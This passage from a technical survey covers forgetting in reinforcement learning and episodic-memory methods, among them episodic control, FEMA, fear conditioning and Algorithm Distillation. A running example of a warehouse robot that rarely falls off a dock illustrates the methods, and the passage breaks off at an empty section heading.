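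Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tested whether a model forgets earlier tasks as it learns a series of them by reinforcement learning. They suspected that previous studies had underestimated forgetting by using too narrow a range of tasks, or old datasets that may have been in a model's original training data. Their own benchmark has five recent tasks that combine images and reasoning, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks, as did models trained with supervised fine-tuning. This contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, though it is consistent with the finding that it usually causes less.

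Luo and colleagues also explain why the usual KL penalty fails to prevent this. GRPO measures the distance between policies on the current task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier ones. In the warehouse, the penalty could be zero on every trip through the long aisle even if the robot's choice at the dock had reversed. If H is the length of an answer in tokens and B is the range of possible rewards, they prove that

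loss on the old task ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

where KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is demanding. For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards from 0 to 1, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a divergence of at most 0.00002 per token.

After each task, their remedy marks the weights that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. This consistently reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. It protects what the model learned earlier without storing old data or a record of the episodes behind that learning.

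A model can also forget how to answer some questions while its average score rises. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight versions of each model during training with GRPO. They counted the questions that at least one saved version had answered correctly but the final version got wrong. The table gives this count as a percentage of all the questions in each test.

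| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 | 17.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 19.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.4 | 16.3 | 38.9 |

Part of this forgetting is luck. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so eight versions that only guessed would show "forgetting" on 65% of the questions. Answers on the two mathematics tests are harder to guess, and the losses there are still substantial. Many answers switched between right and wrong several times, which looks more like fluctuation than a steady loss. The earlier versions were still useful. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, dividing 64 attempts among all eight versions raised the share of problems solved by over 19 percentage points compared with giving all 64 to the final version.

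Replay is still a common defence against forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying data from the original training greatly reduces forgetting, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers mixed such data with answers generated by the original model. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the latest version of a model answer old questions and replay only the answers that score well. These methods preserve what a model does right, but they train it to imitate the stored answers, so replaying a mistake would teach the model to repeat it.

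### Is forgetting curable?

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He proposes two changes to how networks learn. Each weight would have its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. The program would also keep adding units with random weights and use training to determine which are useful.

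Both ideas would help in the example with two weights. If weight a had a small step size, the gains from other left turns would not raise the estimate for the dock. A new unit that responded only to those other turns could represent the gains instead. The estimate for the dock would stay at −2, and the robot could still learn about the new packing station.

So far, this is only a plan. Sutton points to a published algorithm, continual backprop, that adds new units, and he hopes to combine the two ideas well in the next couple of years. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, says there is still "absolutely an algorithmic gap" and doubts that the method could work on an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, and they made it on an investor's podcast.

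The experiments don't show that forgetting is inevitable in neural networks. CLEAR nearly eliminated it on three tasks, and the large models in *Simple Recipe Works* showed little of it without special measures to prevent it. But those agents had plenty of experience with every task they needed to remember. Sutton's program would have to learn from experience which weights to protect, and one fall in 10,000 trips gives it very little to learn from.

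## Episodic control: acting on the recalled outcome of a similar situation

An agent can use a single fall without having to store it in its weights. In episodic control, the agent stores the returns that followed its actions in a memory outside the network. When it reaches a similar situation, it looks up those returns and takes the action with the highest one. The robot would do this lookup when it arrived at the corner of the dock, whereas DQN never consults its replay buffer when choosing an action. But researchers first designed episodic control to repeat successes, and a widely cited early rule for storing returns can erase the record of a fall.

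### Acting on a single memory

The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, Lengyel and Dayan (2007) argued that a person or animal may have reason to act on the memory of one event, even though the statistics of many events seem a better guide, because those statistics are hard to use. An agent that plans with a statistical model has to search a tree of possible actions and consequences. The tree soon becomes too large to search fully, so the agent has to approximate, which introduces errors. These errors do most harm early in learning, when the agent has too little data to tell good actions from bad ones clearly. Q-learning avoids the search but needs a lot of experience, because it builds each estimate on other estimates.

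Their episodic controller is much simpler. Whenever it receives a larger reward than expected, it stores the sequence of states and actions that led there. If it later reaches a state in a stored sequence, it repeats the rest of the sequence. If several sequences pass through that state, it follows the one that yielded the most reward.

In simulations on small decision trees, this method beat an error-prone planner during the first few rounds of experience, and its lead lasted longer in more complex trees. Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the planner's errors by hand, so the exact length of the lead means little. The episodic controller hardly improved with further experience. It also could not have learned from the robot's fall, because it stored only sequences that ended in unusually large rewards.

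### Model-free episodic control

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned this idea into an agent that could play Atari games and find its way through 3D mazes. It works as follows:

1. **Encode the state.** The program reduces each screen image to 64 numbers. One way is to multiply the pixels by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two images are.
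2. **Look up each action.** Every action has its own table of states and returns. If the current state is in the table, the program reads its value. If not, it averages the values of the most similar states (11 of them in the Atari games).
3. **Act.** The agent takes the action with the highest value, except for an occasional random action.
4. **Store the returns.** When the episode ends, the program works backwards through it, computes the return from each step onward, and updates the tables.

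For a return R after action a in state s, the update is

Q(s, a) ← R, if the table has no entry for s and a

Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R), otherwise

As Ramani points out, the stored values are therefore estimates of the highest return the agent could get, not the return it should expect.

This agent can learn from one episode because it doesn't have to adjust a network's weights in small steps. In all five Atari games that Blundell and colleagues tested, it learned faster at first than DQN, DQN with prioritized replay, and A3C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function. Some of these methods later overtook it in *Q\*bert* and *River Raid*.

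The difference was larger in the mazes. In one, the agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected and lost 1 for each lemon. Episodic control needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that took A3C over 40 million steps. Another maze had an apple at one end and lemons at the other three. The episodic agent averaged above zero there after 20 to 30 million frames, but A3C never did. Blundell and colleagues explain that A3C came across rewards too rarely to change its policy much, whereas the episodic agent could use the few informative episodes immediately.

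### What the maximum does to a mistake

The lemons show that this agent can learn to avoid something that always turns out badly. A mistake that only sometimes ends badly is different. Suppose the robot turns onto the dock three times from exactly the same state, with returns of +10, −100 and +8:

| Trip | Return | Stored maximum | Mean so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 | 10 | −45 |
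| 3 | +8 | 10 | −27.3 |

After three trips the table contains a 10, just as it would if the robot had never fallen. If the long aisle reliably earns 5, the robot will choose the dock, although the aisle has the higher mean return. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the table keeps only the highest return.

If the fall had happened on the first trip, the table would have contained −100 and the robot would have avoided the dock. But a single safe trip, perhaps after a random action, would have permanently replaced the −100. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that a stored value can never decrease, which would make the agent strongly risk-seeking in an environment with chance events. They also tried storing each new return without taking the maximum, but this performed worse in preliminary experiments.

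Using the maximum makes sense if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Returns can then differ only because of what the agent did afterwards. If the robot fell because it sped up three steps after the turn, it can make the same turn again, drive slowly, and earn +10. The maximum values the turn by the best trip that can follow it, while the mean also counts trips spoiled by later mistakes. This helps early in training, when poor actions spoil many trips that started well.

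If a wheel slips by chance, however, the robot can't repeat the trip that earned +10 at will. The stored maximum then reflects luck, and more experience makes the overestimate worse. Suppose each trip on a route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining 100 points and otherwise loses 1. The route's average return is about −0.9, but after 1,000 trips there is a 63% chance that the stored value is 100.

Blundell and colleagues argue that nearly deterministic situations are common in everyday life, since a person who leaves a room and comes back usually finds the same room. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) repeats the argument. But the dock is also nearly deterministic, since it behaves the same way on 9,999 trips out of 10,000. An engineer could therefore reasonably choose the maximum and lose the record of the only trip that shows the danger.

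The maximum applies only when the agent returns to exactly the same encoded state. In the Atari games, between 10% and 60% of lookups found an exact match, but in the mazes fewer than 0.1% did. A robot with a camera would rarely see exactly the same image twice, so the fall would usually keep its own entry of −100. If the lookup found the fall and ten safe trips worth +10 each, the average would be (10 × 10 − 100) / 11 = 0, and the robot would take the aisle.

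After 10,000 trips over the dock, though, the lookup would have many safe trips to choose from. If all the trips looked equally similar, the fall would be among the nearest 11 on only about one visit in 900, and the dock would look safe on the others. Recall by similarity helps most if the fall had a visible cause. If the floor was wet and the encoding reflects this, the robot will recall the fall mainly when the floor is wet again, which is more useful than any average over all trips.

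### Neural episodic control

A random matrix can't learn that a wet patch matters more than the colour of a parcel. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains a neural network to encode the state. The network learns from rewards, so states with similar values tend to get similar encodings. These encodings are the keys for looking up entries. For each action, the agent finds the 50 entries with the closest keys and averages their values, giving closer entries more weight.

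Their method also replaces the maximum with a gradual update like that of Q-learning. If the key is already in the memory, the program moves the stored value a fraction α of the way towards the new estimate. With α = 0.5, the stored value would be 10 after the first dock trip, −45 after the second and −18.5 after the third. The fall now lowers the stored value, but its influence would fade if the robot kept using the dock. Ten more safe trips at +10 would bring the value back to 9.97. A smaller α makes the fall's influence fade more slowly but makes it weaker initially. Pritzel and colleagues found that they could use a high α, which suits an agent that needs to learn quickly.

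The new estimate is an n-step return with n = 100, so if the robot falls 30 steps after turning onto the dock, the penalty changes the estimated value of the turn in a single update. Neither this method nor the one it builds on needs reward clipping, so a large penalty keeps its full size.

When the memory is full, a new entry overwrites the one that has gone longest without being retrieved. This helps the robot keep its record of the fall, because every time it passes the corner, it looks up the turn onto the dock before deciding against it. Each lookup that finds the record also protects it from being overwritten.

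Pritzel and colleagues compared the methods on 57 Atari games. The table gives the median score, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

| Frames of play | DQN | DQN with prioritized replay | Model-free episodic control | Neural episodic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7 | −2.4 | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| 4 million | 2.4 | 2.7 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| 10 million | 15.7 | 22.4 | 45.4 | 54.6 |
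| 20 million | 26.8 | 38.6 | 55.9 | 72.0 |
| 40 million | 52.7 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 83.3 |

Both episodic methods learned much faster at first, and the version with learned keys did better throughout. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, prioritized replay had overtaken both. Average scores differed even more, at 332 for prioritized replay and 145 for neural episodic control, because a few games with very high scores raise the average.

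These results measure how fast an agent learns to score, not whether it avoids old mistakes. The memory also contains less than the word "episodic" suggests, because each entry is only an encoded state and a number. The robot can't tell from a value of −18.5 for the dock whether it once fell there or has always been slow there. The entry doesn't include the date of a fall, the policy version in use at the time, or what happened after the correction.

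### Combining recall with a trained network

Since episodic control learns fast but levels off early, later systems combine it with a network that learns more slowly. One approach is to use recalled returns only in training. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* argues that a table of returns and DQN complement each other, and adds the table's values to what DQN learns from. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov (2021), in *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory*, extend the idea to agents that choose continuous actions, such as the force on each joint of a robot. A separate table for each action is impossible there, so they store the state and action together. The network learns by minimizing

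(1 − α)(Q − usual target)² + α(Q − recalled return)²

where the recalled return is a weighted average over similar entries, and α is between 0.1 and 0.15. Suppose the usual target for the dock has drifted up to +1, while the recalled return is −20. With α = 0.1, the best estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the memory would keep the robot off the dock. However, this only works if the training batches include the dock. The method replays transitions more often if they led to high returns, so it would rarely replay the fall.

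After 200,000 steps, this agent's average return was higher than that of soft actor-critic (SAC) on two of five simulated control tasks, equal on one, and lower on two. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov also found that recalled returns were lower than the network's estimates. The returns came from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, and they helped correct the network's tendency to overestimate values.

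*Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past* (Hansen, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2018) presents Ephemeral Value Adjustments, a method that uses DQN's replay buffer when the agent acts. Every 20 steps, the agent finds similar past states in the buffer and retrieves the 50 steps that followed each one. It then works backwards through each sequence, valuing the action it took at the recorded reward plus the value of the next state, and all other actions at the network's current estimates. The agent uses the resulting values to adjust the network's estimates, and discards each adjustment after acting on it.

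In a small coin-collecting game, this immediately improved a trained DQN agent's score without changing any of its weights. On 55 Atari games, the method matched the final score of Hansen and colleagues' own DQN baseline after 40 million frames. The estimates for untaken actions were essential. When the program only added up the recorded rewards, the agent did much worse than DQN and its training became unstable in several games, because its values depended too heavily on how well the old policy had played.

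However, that improvement could hide the robot's fall. Suppose the robot recalls the turn onto the dock, and the network estimates that it could still have turned round safely one step before the edge. The calculation assumes that the robot will turn round there, so the penalty for the fall doesn't lower the value of the turn onto the dock. That value is too high if the robot can slip before it has time to turn round. The replay buffer also eventually discards the fall, as it does in DQN.

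Hansen and colleagues found that they could phase out the adjustments after training without lowering the Atari scores, presumably because the network had already learned what it could from the memory. An engineer would still have good reason to leave the memory on to handle a rare fall.

Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, criticize earlier methods for assuming a nearly deterministic environment. Their agent stores whole trajectories instead of single states. A recurrent network compresses the episode so far into one vector. It learns to do this by reconstructing what came after an earlier step when given a noisy version of that step. To evaluate an action, the agent predicts how the vector would change and looks up the values of similar trajectories.

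A trajectory gives the robot more to compare than a picture of the corner does. A fast approach with a heavy load gets a different vector from a slow approach with an empty tray, so the robot can distinguish the risky turn from the safe one. Each new return also adjusts the values of several similar trajectories a little, instead of replacing them with a maximum. But the robot sometimes reads the highest value among the neighbours from memory instead of their average, which makes its estimates somewhat too optimistic again.

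Le and colleagues also replace the fixed mixing weight with a small network that sets how much the agent relies on the memory in each situation. They tested the combined agent on control tasks with random disturbances to the states, movements or rewards, and report that it learned faster and better than DQN or the earlier episodic methods. These disturbances occur throughout training, so the agent encounters them far more often than the robot falls.

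### A memory for falls

Miao (2026) notes in *Learning From Failures* that most episodic memories favour successful trajectories. A robot learning to walk produces few of these early in training because it keeps falling over. Miao's method, Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), stores the failures and steers the agent away from them. It can be added to existing algorithms such as PPO and SAC.

FEMA builds its memory from episodes that end early because of a fall or a collision:

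1. The program stores the last K steps of each failed episode and computes the return H from each step to the end.
2. It trains a network that encodes the state and action together. One output of this network, the risk head, learns to predict −(H − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the training batch. Lower returns therefore mean higher risk.
3. It updates the memory after every M new failures, with M usually between 100 and 300.

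When the agent acts, the method uses the memory to choose between several actions:

1. The policy proposes N candidate actions, usually 5 or 10.
2. The program finds stored failures whose states are within a set distance ε of the current state, and keeps those with the lowest returns.
3. It gives each candidate the score S = D − λρ. D measures how far the candidate is from the recalled failures, ρ is its estimated risk, and λ sets the weight of that risk.
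4. The agent takes the candidate with the highest score.

At the corner, the robot could therefore recall the fall and reject a turn like the one that led to it, even if the policy had drifted back towards the dock. Intrinsic fear instead changes the training targets, and the network still chooses the action.

#### How much it helps

Miao tested FEMA with three algorithms on four simulated walking tasks. The table gives the improvement in sample efficiency over the same algorithm without FEMA. CrossQ is a recent off-policy method.

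| Task | With SAC | With PPO | With CrossQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 33.62% | 1.98% | 48.74% |
| Walker2d | 61.86% | 44.54% | 47.41% |
| Hopper | 45.00% | 25.45% | 50.98% |
| Ant | 17.54% | 11.86% | 8.33% |

The mean of these twelve figures is 33.11%, the overall improvement Miao reports. The clearest evidence that FEMA prevents falls comes from Humanoid with CrossQ. Between 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, episodes lasted 829 steps on average with FEMA and 431 without it, out of a maximum of 1,000.

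The results with PPO are less certain. Miao ran each combination five times and reports the best average return and its spread:

| Task | PPO | PPO with FEMA |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 903 ± 190 | 1,103 ± 599 |
| Walker2d | 4,005 ± 217 | 4,539 ± 176 |
| Hopper | 2,434 ± 638 | 3,240 ± 22 |
| Ant | 229 ± 133 | 428 ± 395 |

On Hopper, FEMA raised the return and made the runs much more consistent. On Humanoid and Ant, the spread across runs with FEMA is larger than the improvement, so five runs can't establish that it helped.

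Miao also compares FEMA with Kuznetsov and Filchenkov's method and concludes that conventional episodic control works badly when there are many early failures. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov's method had a return of only 833 on Ant, against 4,175 for plain SAC, but on Walker2d it beat plain SAC by 4,538 to 4,103. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of storing failures, because the two methods build on different algorithms, and one uses its memory to choose actions while the other uses it in training.

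Miao also trained a two-legged robot with PPO and FEMA in 4,096 parallel simulations. The real robot then climbed a flight of stairs with 10 cm steps in about seven seconds. Plain PPO did too badly in simulation for Miao to try it on the real robot, so there is no hardware comparison for the stair climb.

FEMA also needs tuning, and the best settings varied between tasks and algorithms. On Hopper, a distance threshold ε of 0.03 worked well. With 0.01, the agent found too few relevant failures and learned slowly. With 0.50, it recalled so many that it became overcautious, and its best return was much lower. Updating the memory after every 200 or 300 failures instead of every 100 also hurt performance later in training. The algorithms without FEMA used the best settings from their original papers, so some of FEMA's improvement over them may come from the extra tuning.

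#### Frequent early falls and rare late ones

FEMA targets the frequent falls of an agent that can't yet walk, which is a different problem from the robot's rare fall at the dock. If each update requires 100 failures, and the robot falls once in 10,000 trips over the dock, the first update comes after about a million trips. An engineer could set M to 1, but the risk head would then have to learn from the last few steps of a single trip.

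The risk head also trains only on failures, so it can learn which recorded moments were worse than others but not how often similar moments ended safely. Its score, like the one in intrinsic fear, is therefore not a true probability of falling.

Finally, FEMA can choose only from the actions that the policy proposes. If the policy gives the dock a probability of 0.8, all ten candidates lead there about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the policy drifts until that probability is 0.99, this happens about 90% of the time, so FEMA would usually have no safe alternative when the robot most needs one. Designers could avoid this by always including a known safe action, such as taking the long aisle.

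### Learning fear from examples

FEMA's agent has to fail before it can store a failure. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives its agent examples of danger in advance. It tests the agent in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D environment where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ends the episode but carries no penalty, so an agent that has never found the goal gets no signal that the street is worse than wandering until time runs out.

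Sanchez and colleagues recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the street and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. They trained a network with an external memory to tell the two kinds apart. As the agent moves, the network compares its last three views with the stored examples. If the estimated probability of danger exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. PPO trains the agent to avoid this penalty, so the memory affects the agent's actions only through training.

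The method uses sequences of images because a single picture of the street can't show whether the agent is walking towards it or just passing by. Sanchez and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with an earlier version that used single images. Each episode could last up to 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Episode length (steps) | Average reward from the task |
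|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 ± 18.5 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | 0.001 |

With the low and middle thresholds, the agent survived longer than with plain PPO. With the high threshold, it ignored all but the closest matches and survived for a slightly shorter time. None of the agents learned the task. Those with fear of sequences occasionally reached the goal, but their average reward stayed close to zero, while an earlier method that relied on a known optimal policy had scored 0.769.

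The agent with fear of single images did worst because it received a negative reward all the time, about 29.6 points over 60.8 steps, or roughly half a point per step. It lost the least reward by ending the episode early, so it learned to walk into the street. A designer who wants the robot to fear the dock must therefore make sure the penalty stops when the robot moves away, or falling off the edge may become the better option.

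Examples from outside are most useful when the agent's first mistake would leave it no chance to learn. Like the mentor in Cohen and colleagues' proposal, whoever supplies them must already know the danger. The researchers supplied the 38 dangerous sequences, so the agent avoided the street without keeping any record of its own failures.

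## Agents that use the record of earlier policy versions

A table of past returns doesn't preserve the sequence of error, correction and result. Every training run produces this sequence, and a program only has to save it. Several methods save all or part of it, but the agent that learns from the record is often not the one that made the mistakes.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network on the learning histories of other agents. A learning history is the ordered record of what an agent observed, did and earned, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. The method works in three stages:

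1. A standard algorithm, called the source, learns many related tasks separately, and the program saves the history of each run.
2. The program trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the source's next action from the steps before it. The transformer's context, the stretch of history it can process at once, covers several episodes.
3. The transformer starts a new task with an empty context. Each step it takes joins the context, along with the reward, but its weights no longer change.

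Training in the second stage minimizes

−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action the source took, and hₜ₋₁ is the history before that step. The transformer therefore only imitates the source, whether the source acted well or badly.

Imitation can still produce improvement, because the source's policy gets better over its history. Suppose the context contains three trips on which a robot wandered and one on which it found the packing station. On the next trip, the source usually heads for the station more directly. To predict this, the transformer has to learn how behaviour changes after experience. When it acts on its own predictions, its behaviour changes in the same way. Shuffling the episodes, as DQN shuffles transitions, would put good trips before bad ones as often as after them, leaving no improvement to predict.

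#### Mistakes compared with expert data

Most of the test tasks require the agent to find something it can't see. In Dark Room, the agent looks for an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own position. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find a key and then a door, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations. Watermaze is a 3D environment with a hidden platform, and the agent sees only camera images. The training histories came from A3C for the grid tasks (2,000 histories) and DQN for Watermaze (4,000).

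The transformer improved from episode to episode on new tasks in all these environments, with less experience than the source needed. Its final performance matched that of RL² on the grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. RL² uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to do well over several episodes.

Laskin and colleagues then trained the same network, with equally long contexts, on expert episodes only. Its performance stayed flat or got worse in Dark Room, the harder version and Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent sometimes starts near the key. An expert walks straight to the goal, so the training data contained no examples of an agent searching for one. In another test, both networks started with a context of episodes from a partly trained policy. The expert-trained network stayed at about that policy's level, while the other improved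 until it was nearly optimal.

A network trained on histories that include mistakes can therefore learn something it wouldn't learn from successes alone. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the expert data lack both the mistakes and the sequence. Training on the same histories with the episodes shuffled would separate the effect of order from the effect of including mistakes.

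The transformer began to improve within its context when the context was about one episode long, and it needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. It also needed varied training tasks. In Key-to-Door, it didn't improve on new tasks after training on 18 tasks or fewer, improved a little with 37 to 151, and did best with 1,212 or 2,424.

#### What the transformer would do with a fall

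A transformer trained on histories from many warehouses, each with a danger in a different place, could learn that robots avoid a place after falling there. A single fall in its context could then change its next trip without changing its weights. But if the context covers four trips, the fall drops out after four more, whereas DQN's buffer kept it for 10,000 trips. The transformer would also imitate the source agents' failings, so if they drifted back to their docks, it would learn to do the same.

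Laskin and colleagues collected the histories in a way that causes another problem for rare events. Their A3C source ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and saved each copy's history separately. When one copy falls, the shared policy changes for all of them, but only that copy's history contains the fall, so the other 99 contain a correction with no visible cause. In one experiment they also kept only every tenth episode, which made the transformer learn faster but would discard a single fall 90% of the time. This did no harm in their tasks, which had rewards of 0 or 1 and no catastrophes.

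### Compressing older history

Contexts are short because a transformer's computation grows with the square of their length. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, explain what a short context costs. They show that an ideally trained transformer chooses actions with probability

P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where x is the context and the sum runs over the possible tasks M. In words, the transformer estimates which task it is facing and then acts as the source would on that task.

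Suppose robots occasionally fell off the dock in 1% of the training warehouses and never in the others. A single fall in the context then shows that this warehouse is one of the dangerous ones. Once the fall drops out of the context, only recent trips through the long aisle remain. Those trips don't show whether the warehouse is dangerous, because source agents also use the long aisle before they discover the short cut.

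Ma, Zheng and Xiao's remedy is a second transformer that compresses older history into a summary of fixed size. The most recent steps remain in full. When they fill the available space, the second transformer combines them with the old summary to produce a candidate for a new one. Apart from a small learned correction, the update is

new summary = (1 − g) × old summary + g × candidate

where g lies between 0 and 1, and the network sets it separately for each number in the summary.

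In a test of this, the agent chose between slot machines for 50 plays, went through a series of meaningless steps without reward, and then made 50 more plays on the same machines. Plain Algorithm Distillation with a short context lost the record of the first 50 plays and had to explore again. With a long context, it performed well after 50 meaningless steps, the number in its training data, but much worse after 100 or 200. The version with a summary did as well as the source algorithm after 100 and 200 steps.

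It also needed less computation. In the table, each step of experience takes up three tokens of context.

| Task | Context, plain method (tokens) | Context, with summary (tokens) | Computation per action, relative to plain method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 19% |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 42% |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 1,200 | 300 | 7% |

The new method scored higher than plain Algorithm Distillation on both grids and generally did at least as well on Meta-World, but it was harder to train. It needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance on the interrupted slot machines, and Ma, Zheng and Xiao name unstable training as a key limitation.

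Even during the longest interruption, the summary had to last through only about five compressions. With the Meta-World settings, the program compresses every 60 steps, so the robot's 100,000 safe trips would involve about 167,000 compressions. Even if g averaged only 0.001, almost nothing of the original summary would remain. Information about the fall would last only if the network copied it into each new candidate, and nobody has tested whether it would do this for a single event for that long.

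### Data needs and instability

Algorithm Distillation needs a lot of training data. For one experiment, Laskin and colleagues generated 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 tasks. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, calculate that this comes to as many as 204.8 million steps. They reached similar performance with 7.5 million, 27 times fewer, by adding a layer to the transformer that finds earlier points in the context where the same short sequence occurred and passes on what came next. At the corner of the dock, this layer would find the robot's earlier visits, provided they were still in the context.

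The factor of 27 may overstate the saving, because Laskin and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest data set that would work. But the lookup clearly helped when training tasks were scarce. With only 100 tasks in Key-to-Door, plain Algorithm Distillation levelled off at a poor score, while the version with the lookup performed almost optimally.

Training is also unreliable. A transformer can gain the ability to learn from its context, then lose it as training continues and it comes to rely on information stored in its weights. The training loss does not reliably show whether the model has this ability. With 1,000 histories in Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues had to try just over 20 random combinations of settings to find the best model with the lookup, and more than 400 without it.

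The training histories for the image-based tasks came from a program that already knew the goal, rather than from trained source agents. Random noise was added to the program's actions and gradually reduced. Behaviour therefore improves over the course of each history, but no mistake causes a correction. A transformer trained on these histories could still learn new tasks from its context. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a transformer has learned to connect a particular correction with the mistake that led to it.

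### Restoring what a network had worked out

An agent may also return to a task it left earlier. If the robot moves to a second warehouse and then goes back to the first, it shouldn't have to explore the first one again. *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in agents similar to RL². The agent's network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains, and its inputs include the last action and reward. After training on many tasks, the network can learn a new one by changing its internal activity, called the cell state, without changing its weights. By the end of the task, the cell state contains what the agent has found out, but the program then normally resets it.

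Ritter and colleagues' program saves the cell state first, together with a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears later, the program retrieves the saved state with the closest cue and adds it to the current one:

new state = i × input + f × current state + r × saved state

The network sets the gates i, f and r at each step to control how much of each part to let in. When the researchers instead fed the saved state to the network as an ordinary input, performance fell to chance.

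In one test, the agent chose between ten slot machines, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%. The cue was one of ten binary codes, each of which came up ten times in random order. The agent earned far more with the memory than without it, even when the version without memory could see the code. In another version of the test, the cue was a handwritten character that looked different each time. The agent still lost less each time the same character returned, although its weights were frozen. On a 4 × 4 grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched for the goal on its first visit and took one of the shortest paths to it on its second.

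Murphy and colleagues say papers often wrongly call this kind of memory episodic. The saved state might make the robot avoid the dock, but the robot couldn't retrieve the reason, a fall, from that state. The cues in these tests were also unusually clear, and the program had information about when each task began and ended.

The method also relies on the network processing a restored state in roughly the same way as it did the original. A state that version 20 saved could have a different effect on version 60, because the weights have changed. In most of the experiments, the program cleared the memory after every 100 episodes, so saved states never became very old.

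### Learning what to look up

An agent can avoid that difficulty by storing the raw trajectories and encoding them again with its current network. Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach. Their agent retrieves information as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of trajectories from a store, which can be the agent's own replay buffer.
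2. For each step of each trajectory, one network summarizes what came before it and another summarizes what came after.
3. The agent compares its current situation with the "before" summaries and selects the most relevant trajectories and states. Goyal and colleagues used the top ten of each.
4. It computes a weighted average of the corresponding "after" summaries and uses this to estimate its Q-values.

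At the corner, the robot would therefore look for trips that had reached a similar point in a similar way and retrieve what happened next. In most forms of episodic control, a fixed rule compares the states. Here training adjusts the comparison to improve the agent's performance, so the agent also learns which past experiences are worth retrieving. A penalty on the amount of retrieved information discourages lookups that don't help.

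On Atari games, an agent that retrieved its own earlier experience learned faster and scored higher than the same agent (R2D2) without retrieval. It also did better on three groups of tasks where it learned from a fixed dataset, some of which came from other agents and other tasks.

A single fall would still be hard to retrieve. If the store contained 100,000 trips and the program drew 1,000 of them, the fall would be in the batch only 1% of the time. The agent also has to learn that falls are worth looking up, and it gets little practice if a fall is relevant only once in thousands of trips. The trajectories also don't include the policy's version number.

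### Earlier versions as opponents

A program can also save the old policies themselves. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, trained in a league of agents that included frozen copies of earlier versions.

Rock, paper, scissors shows why it helps to train against earlier versions. An agent that trains only against its latest version can get stuck in a cycle, learning paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. If frozen copies of all three versions stay in the league, a return to rock immediately loses games to the old version that plays paper, so the agent doesn't have to remember that rock once failed. These games are also new data from the current policy, so the algorithm can use them without the importance weights that old episodes need.

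The danger to the robot is a dock rather than an opponent, so a frozen version 10 couldn't penalize version 60 for going back there. An engineer could still use frozen versions as a warning. If version 20 would take the long aisle where version 60 turns left, the engineer has a reason to investigate before the robot falls.

### Earlier failures as a guide to later ones

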